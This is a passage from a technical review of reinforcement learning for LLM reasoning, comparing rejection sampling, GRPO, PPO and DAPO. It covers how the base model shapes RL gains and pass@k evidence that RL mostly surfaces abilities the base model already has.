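| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 | – | – | – | – |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 46.1 | 17.6 | 13.9 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 47.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 45.9 | 13.7 | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 46.5 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 26.9 |
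| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 | 49.2 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 56.4 | 50.1 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 behind on Llama. The table has no error bars, and gaps this small could easily be chance. Plain RAFT was 4.0 and 2.5 points behind, so adding the ratio and clipping closed almost all of the gap on Qwen. Clipping was essential, because RAFT with the ratio alone did worse than RAFT with neither. PPO trailed GRPO by 3.8 points on Qwen but led by 1.7 points in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, so PPO's rank depends on the setup.

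RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed noticeably around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and the slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues infer that the model had stopped producing varied solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, kept entropy steadier on Llama and improved RAFT++ late in training.

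They also asked why GRPO beats plain Reinforce. On Llama, removing problems whose sampled answers were all wrong from Reinforce raised the training reward more than any other single change. Removing problems whose answers were all correct helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They therefore credit GRPO's advantage mainly to ignoring problems on which every answer failed. DAPO goes further and replaces those problems.

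Weak models often get every answer in a group wrong. At Llama's average starting accuracy of 13%, at least 57% of groups of four would contain no correct answer. Reinforce gives every answer in such a group a weight of −1, which lowers the probability of those answers without providing a correct one to learn from. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, these groups would have no effect, so the harm depends on the reward the experiment assigned to wrong answers.

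However, a result from Xiong and colleagues weakens this explanation. Subtracting the group mean also removes the contribution of groups with only wrong answers, but it didn't improve the reward on its own. It also changes the weights in mixed groups, which may have offset the benefit. The cause remains uncertain because the ablation used only the Llama model and measured reward on training problems.

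### What wrong answers contribute

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight answers per problem. One run learned only from correct answers and another only from wrong ones. A weighted version learned from both, with a reward of +0.1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

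| | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
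| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, the model trained only on its incorrect answers came within 1 point of PPO's pass@1 and matched the base model's pass@256. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7, and the resulting model was already behind the base model at four attempts per problem. The AIME results are much weaker evidence, because a 6.6-point gap is only two problems. Zhu and colleagues also drew only 256 answers per problem, which makes their pass@256 estimates noisy.

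Their explanation starts with a single token. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. If it samples A and the answer is correct, the update to each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to +0.24 for A, −0.18 for B and −0.06 for C. B's logit falls even if B would have led to another correct solution. If the model instead samples C and the answer is wrong, the corresponding values are −0.09 for C, +0.06 for A and +0.03 for B. The logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their existing probabilities.

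A token with a probability of 0.99 in a wrong answer gets a change of only about −0.01, so the penalty barely affects ordinary grammar and well-established steps. Training on wrong answers also stops once the model makes no mistakes, whereas training on correct answers continues and can keep narrowing the model toward whichever solutions it happened to sample.

Penalising mistakes works only if the model's other options are good, which may explain an apparent conflict between Xiong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues found that training on groups in which every answer was wrong harmed a 3B Llama model. Zhu and colleagues describe no filter against such groups and got good results on Qwen, which had far more mathematical training. Training the Llama model only on wrong answers would test this explanation, but neither paper does so.

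Training only on correct answers did not improve a second model, Qwen3-4B, apparently because it reinforced the short answers the model was already giving. Qwen3-4B can reason at length in its "thinking" mode, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode turned off. Learning from wrong answers raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% the model already achieved in thinking mode.

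*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise found that correct answers sharpen existing reasoning patterns while wrong ones encourage exploration, but concluded that training needs both.

### Larger models and harder problems

Rejection sampling fell further behind DAPO on a larger model. In *NFT*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the same problems and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests. The 7B model reached 48.3% with rejection sampling, 49.5% with GRPO and 51.2% with DAPO. The 32B model started at 29.6% and reached 52.8% with rejection sampling and 59.9% with DAPO, so rejection sampling delivered about three-quarters of DAPO's gain.

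At 32B, rejection sampling trailed DAPO most on the hardest tests, by 14 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It trailed by only 3 points on MATH500 and was slightly ahead on AMC 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more as models grow. But their two models also differ in mathematical specialisation, so size may not be the cause.

Their own method, NFT, shows that the advantage doesn't depend on using a conventional RL algorithm. It treats the old model as a mixture of two models, one that writes only correct answers and one that writes only wrong ones. If a quarter of the answers are correct, then

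old model = 0.25 × correct-answer model + 0.75 × wrong-answer model

Fitting the second component to the wrong answers therefore also determines the first, which is the model NFT is meant to produce. NFT, a supervised method, scored 59.2% with a 32B model, close to DAPO. Chen and colleagues proved that NFT's gradient is identical to GRPO's when each problem is suitably weighted and every update uses fresh samples.

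*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) compared 1.5B, 7B and 14B models from one series on judging which of several programs was correct without running them. Including wrong answers in training helped the models pick the best program by roughly the same amount at every size. It helped larger models more with ranking all the programs, and it also kept their training stable.

Difficulty also matters at small scale. *Is it RL or Data?* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 synthetic counting problems of mixed difficulty. Accuracy on new problems was 67.3% before training, 69.6% after rejection sampling and 78.8% after GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the test, where it raised accuracy from 29.0% to 58.0%. Rejection sampling averaged at most 29.7% on those problems, whichever training problems it used.

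Rejection sampling had few hard examples to learn from. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 training problems but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, because the method keeps more answers from problems the model already solves often. Stale samples were also a disadvantage, since the main rejection-sampling runs drew all their answers from the base model, while GRPO sampled new answers at each of its 300 steps. On a smaller training set where GRPO led by 10.9 points, rejection sampling in three rounds closed 3.2 points of the gap. Xiong and colleagues sampled new answers at every iteration and used far more training problems, so the two results are compatible.

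Even with fresh samples, rejection sampling can copy bad reasoning. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on a symbol-rewriting puzzle. A program could check every step, but the reward depended only on the format and the final answer. Rejection sampling improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it, most clearly on the hardest problems. The model trained with rejection sampling made many more invalid steps than the one trained with GRPO.

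For example, suppose that in the group of eight, an invalid step appears in one of the two correct answers and five of the six wrong ones. Rejection sampling reinforces the step because it trains the model to imitate the correct answer containing it. Under GRPO, the step's total weight is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so the model learns to avoid it.

A verifier that passes wrong answers makes the problem worse, since rejection sampling then trains the model to imitate them. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied easy-to-run checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right, such as an incomplete set of software tests. They trained only on the proven failures and improved pass@k over competing methods in code, logic and mathematics.

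Results are more mixed in formal theorem proving, where a computer checks every step of a proof. In *OptProver* (2026), the first round of expert iteration brought the largest gain, and gains shrank in later rounds as the remaining problems became harder. Switching to GRPO does not always help. *PhysProver* (2026) ran GRPO after rejection sampling on the same physics problems, and overall accuracy was still 35.6% after 30 steps.

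Full RL may also be unnecessary for mathematics. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* introduced ReasonMaxxer, which contrasts rollouts from the base model and trains only where the model was uncertain about the next token. It matched or beat RL-trained models on mathematics benchmarks with orders of magnitude less compute.

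## How much do results change when the base model changes?

Changing the base model can move the final score by more than 30 points, even between models of similar size, whereas changing the RL algorithm on Qwen2.5-7B moved accuracy on held-out problems by about 4 points. *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models with GRPO, each on about 8,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests that range from GSM8K's school word problems to AIME 2024. The last column leaves out GSM8K.

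| Base model | Training problems | Before RL | After RL | Gain | Gain without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
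| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 | 18.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B finished 33.2 points behind Qwen2.5-7B, but it had started 29.7 points behind, so most of the gap existed before RL. Average gains were similar, at 15.5 points for the six Qwen models and 16.2 for the other four.

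That similarity depends on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B gained 39.5 points on this test and Mistral-7B gained 53.8, after training on problems from the same source. Qwen2.5-7B already scored 88.2%, so it had little room to improve. On the other five tests, Llama gained 5.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B gained 17.2. But Mistral-Small-24B gained the most on those tests, so a model's developer alone doesn't predict how it responds to RL.

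The ten runs shared most settings but used different training problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* matched the problems' difficulty to each model's ability and gave the weaker models a simpler prompt. The easy problems came from GSM8K and the lowest of MATH's five levels, and the hard ones from MATH's top three levels. When Mistral-7B trained on hard problems, its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did best when trained on hard problems and worst when trained on easy ones.

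A likely reason is that the models differ in the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Mistral-7B started at 4.2% on MATH500. With eight rollouts per problem, at most 29% of groups would be mixed at that success rate. Qwen2.5-7B started at 64.6%, at which up to 97% of groups could be mixed. Using identical problems would not have made the comparison fair either, because the weaker model learns almost nothing from hard problems and the stronger one learns little from easy ones.

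The measured gain also depends on how the base model was tested. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports a MATH500 score of 64.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before training, 30 points higher than Yue and colleagues measured for the same model. After GRPO, the two studies' scores differ by less than 4 points. Different prompts and sampling methods probably explain much of the initial gap. *SimpleRL-Zoo* took the most probable token at each step when testing most base models, but sampled tokens at random when testing the trained ones.

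Nine of the ten models wrote longer answers after training. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has a context window of only about 4,000 tokens. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to check what the extra length contained, looking for four behaviours in answers to olympiad problems: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that fails), enumeration (working through the possible cases) and subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps).

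The share of Mistral-Small-24B's answers that contained verification and backtracking rose from almost none to about half. Verification and enumeration increased three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already showed these behaviours often and changed little. Mistral-7B's longer answers contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why Qwen models respond to RL better than small Llama models:

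- Starting skill: a model that knows more mathematics produces more correct rollouts for RL to reinforce.
- Reasoning habits: a model that sometimes checks its work or tries another approach gives RL useful behaviour to amplify.
- Familiarity with question-and-answer formats: a model that answers the question and then stops wastes fewer rollouts.

A single collection of worked solutions can supply all three, so comparing finished models can't separate their effects. The more useful experiments change a model before RL and try to hold the rest constant.

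### Reasoning habits in the Countdown game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires arithmetic and search but little mathematical knowledge, so it is a good test of a model's reasoning habits.

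Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores, and both trained with PPO for 250 steps. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Starting scores can't explain that gap, and the choice of algorithm probably doesn't either, since PPO and GRPO nearly tied in the earlier Countdown experiment.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count how often the models used verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before RL, Qwen used all four more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B used them more than the 3B Llama but still rarely backtracked. As Qwen improved during RL, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout.

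To test whether the four behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed chosen combinations of them. They call this step priming. After the same RL training, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when the examples included backtracking.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Priming Llama with empty reasoning left it at about 30–35%, as did priming it with placeholder text as long as the real examples, so longer answers alone were not enough. Priming it with solutions that showed the right behaviours but all reached wrong answers worked as well as priming it with correct ones. Starting skill does not easily explain this result, because the examples contained no correct solutions to copy.

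Priming on Countdown solutions might have taught Llama tricks specific to the game, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed its pretraining. They selected one set of mathematical web documents that showed the behaviours and another that rarely did. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets as a question, a line of thought and an answer, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. After RL, Llama matched Qwen if it had trained on the first set but improved little if it had trained on the second. Neither the format nor Qwen's writing style explains the difference, because both sets shared them.

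This is the best evidence for the habits explanation, but it comes from two 3B models and one game, Countdown, which consists almost entirely of trying combinations and checking them. A geometry problem may also require a theorem that a model can't find by backtracking.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect on mathematics. A model was trained on varied solutions it had generated, then trained with RL. Average pass@64 over several benchmarks was 48.1% when the solutions covered 16 strategies, compared with 44.2% for RL alone and 45.7% when a round of STaR, the rejection-sampling method, came before RL. Because the model generated the solutions itself, the gain probably came more from the variety of approaches than from new mathematical facts.

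### What made Llama respond to RL on mathematics

*OctoThinker* started with the same two 3B base models but trained them with GRPO on problems from MATH. Qwen improved on both easy and hard tests, and its answers grew steadily longer. Llama typically wrote a final answer first and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It improved only slightly on some tests and got worse on GSM8K.

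The *OctoThinker* team then mid-trained Llama on different mixtures, using 20 billion tokens in most experiments, and repeated the RL after each one.

| Added to Llama's mid-training | Effect on later RL |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, a set of mathematical web pages | Slight improvement; answers still became repetitive |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, a more refined set | Large improvement |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% short worked solutions | No better than the web pages alone |
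| The same with 1% instruction-following examples added | Better than without them after about 200 steps |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long reasoning examples | Large improvement, but unstable training |

The difference between the two sets of web pages favours the starting skill explanation, because neither set consists mainly of questions and answers. The effect of the instruction examples favours the format familiarity explanation, since 1% of the mixture can't have taught the model much mathematics. The long reasoning examples contain self-correction, which fits the habits explanation, but they also contain correct solutions. Training on these long examples made the run unstable, and performance suddenly fell while answers grew sharply longer. Adding instruction examples didn't prevent this, but raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, kept the run stable for 400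 steps.

Liu and colleagues provide more evidence that a model's starting skill affects how much RL helps. In their experiments, RL barely improved the plain Llama-3.2-3B, but it helped much more after continued pretraining on FineMath. This seems to conflict with *OctoThinker*, where FineMath-4plus helped only slightly. However, the two studies used different prompts, and *OctoThinker* found that changing the prompt could make training much steadier. Knowing which dataset a model was trained on is therefore not enough to predict how RL will go.

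Ordinary tests also don't fully measure how well a model is prepared for RL. When *OctoThinker* extended mid-training to 100 billion tokens, the versions saved after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token version was better after RL.

The final *OctoThinker* recipe used far more data than the tests. It first trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, almost three-quarters of them from a larger set of refined mathematical web pages. It then trained three versions of the resulting model on another 20 billion tokens each, one with long reasoning, one with short solutions and one with both. For the 3B model, the first stage alone raised accuracy on MATH500 from 7.4% to 22.4%.

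After RL, the long-reasoning version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The other two were slightly behind, especially on hard tests, even though they had started higher. Before RL, the long-reasoning version averaged 23.5% on four core tests, compared with 25.5% for the short-solution version and 27.3% for the mixed version. This reversal supports habits over starting skill as the explanation. But the long reasoning came partly from DeepSeek's models, so *OctoThinker* closed the gap with help from a stronger reasoner, not through web text and RL alone.

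### Models pretrained on known data

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways that their developers have not disclosed. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public data. Every main mixture contained mathematical documents, and the researchers varied the amounts of three question-and-answer datasets. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, each in a recognisable style, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language.

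They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K. The 1B models had these scores on MATH500, in percent:

| Question-and-answer data in pretraining | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 10.2 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 | 10.4 |

The models shared an architecture and an RL algorithm, so any differences in their results came from pretraining data or chance. Including OpenMathInstruct2 in the pretraining data raised the score before RL by more than 24 points and roughly doubled the gain from RL. But the dataset's problems resemble those in MATH, and its solutions are in ordinary language, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models became better at math or learned the format.

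In the 150M models, RL shifted almost all answers into the style of one pretraining dataset, usually within the first pass over the training problems. Accuracy rose fastest during the same period, so part of what looks like learning to reason can be a switch to a format in which the model was already more accurate.

RL didn't always move models toward the most accurate answer format. One 150M model was pretrained on four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 and started with 62% of its answers in that style and 28% in TinyGSM's. RL moved it to TinyGSM's style, which was more accurate. A second model had eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1 and started with a similar split, but RL moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its accuracy fell. Size also mattered, as a 1B model trained on all three datasets shifted to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format at the start.

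Zhao and colleagues also tried GRPO and expert iteration. GRPO produced the same shift to one format as PPO but was less stable, and its accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering. Expert iteration consistently scored lower and shifted the format only slightly. The researchers suspect this is because each round restarted from the original base model.

Teaching a model the right format before RL can also hurt results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data before its usual RL. After RL, the model averaged 49.6% without fine-tuning, 44.6% with 20 fine-tuning steps, and 33.5% with 2,000. In *OctoThinker*, however, instruction examples helped when they made up 1% of a mathematical training mixture. A separate stage of only instruction examples seems to narrow the range of answers a model tries, so learning the format helps only if the model keeps exploring.

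In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early in pretraining a model can benefit from RL. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, 20% of them high-quality mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, some runs failed to improve depending on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

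RL improved accuracy less on the harder MATH problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried changing the base model. Quadrupling its size to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL. Keeping it at 1 billion parameters and training it on 10 billion more tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gain substantially larger. Generating more rollouts per problem didn't change the final result in these experiments, which suggests that the base model was the limit. Model size also mostly affected starting accuracy in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 17.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B gained 16.0.

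Bansal and colleagues also found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Measuring pass@k before RL takes little compute and can help in choosing a base model, but it predicts the final level, not necessarily the size of the gain. The extra mathematics data could have improved skill, habits and format together, so this experiment shows that pretraining data matters but not which of the three was responsible.

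### Strong results outside Qwen

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training on seven base models from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. RL applied directly to most of these models left their AIME scores near zero. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, followed by RL, raised the average score on six tests of mathematics, code and science from below 12 to between 29 and 42.

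Much of that improvement came before RL. For Granite-3.3-8B, mid-training on a mathematics mixture raised the average on three mathematics tests from 9.0 to 36.4. The choice of data also mattered more in mid-training than in RL. Including science problems in mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, during the RL that followed, while changing the mixture of problems used in RL made a difference of less than 2 points.

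A training method that helps one model family may not help another. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) added a stage of RL to mid-training, after supervised training on text with reasoning. Llama3-8B then reached higher rewards in its final RL training. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the supervised stage lowered the average score, and the RL stage raised it to 36.6%, only slightly above the original 35.7%. A plausible explanation is that Qwen3 had already seen plenty of similar material.

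Comparing only training rewards can also understate how much the base model matters. *MidTool* (2026) trained 4B and 8B models to use software tools, with and without mid-training on that skill. The models without mid-training learned more slowly during RL but nearly matched the others' reward by the end. The mid-trained models still scored clearly higher on three separate tests of tool use.

The largest gains outside Qwen come from Mistral. *Magistral* (2025) reports training Mistral Medium 3 with a modified version of GRPO and no examples from another reasoning model. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 and from 29.1% to 59.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The starting model was already tuned to follow instructions and scored 91.0% on MATH500, so this was not zero-RL on a weak base. The result still shows that RL can produce large gains in models outside the Qwen family.

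Results can vary widely within one model family, as they do among Mistral's smaller models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-7B-v0.1 averaged 0.2% over repeated attempts at AIME 2024 after RL, and Mistral-Small-24B averaged 13.1%. In *Magistral*, a 24B model from the same Mistral Small 3 release reached 65.8% with RL alone. A version trained to imitate Magistral Medium's reasoning (distillation) scored about the same.

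The gap of more than 50 points between the two 24B runs can't come from the model family. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used about 8,000 problems and cut answers off at 8,192 tokens. Mistral used 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, after removing those that were too easy or never solved. Its final recipe let the 24B model write more than 30,000 tokens. The starting checkpoints may have differed too. A family that seems to respond poorly to RL in a short, low-compute experiment may respond very well in a longer one.

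Llama's record is similarly mixed. Small Llama 3 models did poorly in most of these experiments, but Llama 4 Scout had the highest ceiling in the scaling study by Khatri and colleagues. Outsiders can't tell what changed between the two generations, because Meta has not published the full training data. Olmo 3's data are open, and Ettinger and colleagues included Dolci RL-Zero, a set of problems for the RL-Zero line. Researchers can therefore change the data at one stage, repeat the RL and see what difference it makes.

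## Does reinforcement learning mostly surface abilities the base model already has?

In most of the runs researchers have examined, RL mainly surfaced abilities the base model already had. It made models far more likely to solve problems they could already solve occasionally, but it seldom enabled them to solve problems that the base model failed in hundreds of attempts. Most of the evidence comes from comparing pass@1 with pass@k, which can move in opposite directions.

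Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. The average scores, in percent, are:

| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| 32 | 73.8 | 50.0 |
| 128 | 96.2 | 50.0 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt. With seven or more attempts, the base model does better because it eventually solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

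If the trained model solved B once in a thousand attempts, its pass@128 would be 56%, and the curves would still cross. A lower pass@k can therefore mean that the model still finds a solution, but less often.

### Coverage before and after RL

In the main study of this kind, a best paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL training.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
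|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the trained mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, and the others were the DAPO and Dr. GRPO models. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, usually with a limit of 16,384 tokens. For most models, the researchers drew 128 answers per problem on the larger mathematics tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

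The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO models led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 on AIME 2024, and their base models still overtook them. The same pattern appeared on code and image tasks. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported a preliminary check of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model, and again found no gain in coverage at large k.

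These curves are imprecise at the largest values of k, because Yue and colleagues sampled only as many answers per problem as the largest k they plotted. On AIME 2024, one correct answer among 1,024 can change the score by 3.3 points. The agreement across tests is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

In their controlled Qwen2.5-7B runs for the six-algorithm comparison, RL did not reduce coverage on every problem set at first, but coverage fell as GRPO training continued. On the training problems, GRPO raised pass@1 from the base model's 9.9% to 26.1% at step 150 and 42.5% at step 450, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 66.3% and then 64.3%. On MATH500, all six algorithms had a pass@256 that was 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model's after their standard runs, but by step 450 GRPO was 0.8 points below the base model.

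Nearly every problem the models solved after RL was one they had also solved before it. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published extract of the LiveCodeBench results, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. On Minerva, RL raised the success rate on many problems from low to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems that the model never solved.

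Yue and colleagues then measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for text the model predicts better. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so the trained model's answers were typical of what the base model writes.

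This test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers per model for each, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a decisive step that the base model rarely takes. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, but the base model would produce that token only once in a thousand tries.

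Distillation did widen coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@k curve consistently well above the base model's. Training after pretraining therefore doesn't have to narrow what a model can solve. Distillation and RL probably differ here because distillation trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, while RL can reinforce only what the model itself has written.

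### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model could therefore seem to solve hard problems by luck.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the models had reasoned soundly on the hardest problems each had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with sound solutions to 23. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed 12 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes guess without writing any reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems, the base model had solved seven, with sound reasoning on five and one unclear case, and the trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the code results,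 because a program has to pass every test.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion with a stricter measure. Their CoT-Pass@K uses the usual pass@k formula but counts an answer as correct only if its chain of thought, the written reasoning, is correct too. This rules out answers like one Qwen2.5-32B gave to an AIME problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and put a point in the wrong place, but still arrived at the right answer, 480.

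Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. Its lead was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions. On Minerva, RL did not improve performance. They suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from DAPO's training data.

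An 8B model judged the reasoning, checking each solution three times. Requiring all three checks to agree removes random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. The judge also had instructions to flag missing steps, which may count against a base model that writes short solutions. CoT-Pass@K could therefore partly measure how completely a model writes out its steps. Even so, the AIME result weakens the claim that base models match trained ones at large k, because the manual checks supporting that claim covered only a handful of AIME problems and a smaller model.

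Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain sound reasoning, and that these reach the right result 90% of the time, compared with 30% for answers with flawed reasoning. The mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation 0.49. Under GRPO, answers with sound reasoning get an average advantage of +0.97, and those with flawed reasoning get −0.24. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

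The process is slow. In a repeat of DAPO's training, many correct answers to easy training problems still contained flawed reasoning after 180 steps. The argument also assumes that the model writes some sound solutions before training, so it fits the view that RL amplifies abilities the base model already has.

### Lost variety

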